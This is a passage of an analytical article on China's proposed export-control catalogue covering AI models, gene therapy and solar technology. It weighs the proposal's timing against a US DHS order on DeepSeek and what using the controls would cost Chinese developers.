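The proposal came out too early to be a reply to the order's publication. Beijing could have learned from DeepSeek by late June that Washington was considering a ban, but preparations for the proposal go back at least that far. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, a blog post from July, dates the closed-door talks to June, and Yuyuan Tantian says officials began work on the draft in the first half of the year. Yuyuan Tantian is a state-media account with an interest in making the proposal look routine, but foreign reporting supports what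 it says. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of 21 July that regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) on limiting transfers abroad.

The contents don't look like a reply to the DeepSeek order either. China would have little reason to answer a chatbot ban by restricting the manufacture of solar cells and the ownership of gene therapies.

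### What it would cost China to use the tool

The Commerce Ministry could use the finished catalogue against the United States by refusing export licences for new open models. This would have little immediate effect, because American companies already have copies of the current models and Beijing cannot take them back. The companies would suffer only as those copies became outdated and better Chinese models were kept in China. By then, many companies would have switched to open models from American or European developers.

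Chinese developers would lose more. AsiaOne attributes Chinese models' gains abroad since early 2025 to lower prices and improving quality. In its 20 October statement, the Commerce Ministry defended Chinese AI companies as reliable suppliers to users around the world. If Beijing held back DeepSeek's next model, it would cut off far more of those users than DHS did, since the American order affects only federal agencies and their suppliers. It would also abandon the American start-ups that had asked Washington to leave Chinese open models alone.

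Even if Beijing never refuses a licence, a company choosing a model to build on for several years may pick one from outside China because of the uncertainty. The officials in the summer talks considered keeping the most capable future models inside the country. Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear but advised readers to stop assuming that every future release would be open.

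The ministries seem to have understood this, because the proposal protects the main ways Chinese companies earn money or win users abroad. The biomedicine entries, for example, would ban companies from selling their gene therapy platforms to foreigners but let them license the technology. Global Times puts the industry's overseas licensing deals at more than $130 billion in 2025.

Even so, the controls on closed models could hurt Chinese companies. The easiest way to offer such a model abroad would be through an app or API, often with servers in China, an arrangement DHS considers a danger to its data. A cautious foreign customer would rather run the model on its own machines, but the Chinese supplier would need a licence to provide it that way.

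Beijing could do itself less harm by using the catalogue against a single deal, refusing a licence when an American company wants to buy a Chinese AI start-up or its chip designs. Users of Chinese models abroad would notice nothing, but the start-up's founders and investors would lose a buyer, and other start-ups would find it harder to attract one. The law firm CMS already expects technology deals with Chinese companies to take longer, because Chinese citizens who break the export rules may now be barred from leaving the country.
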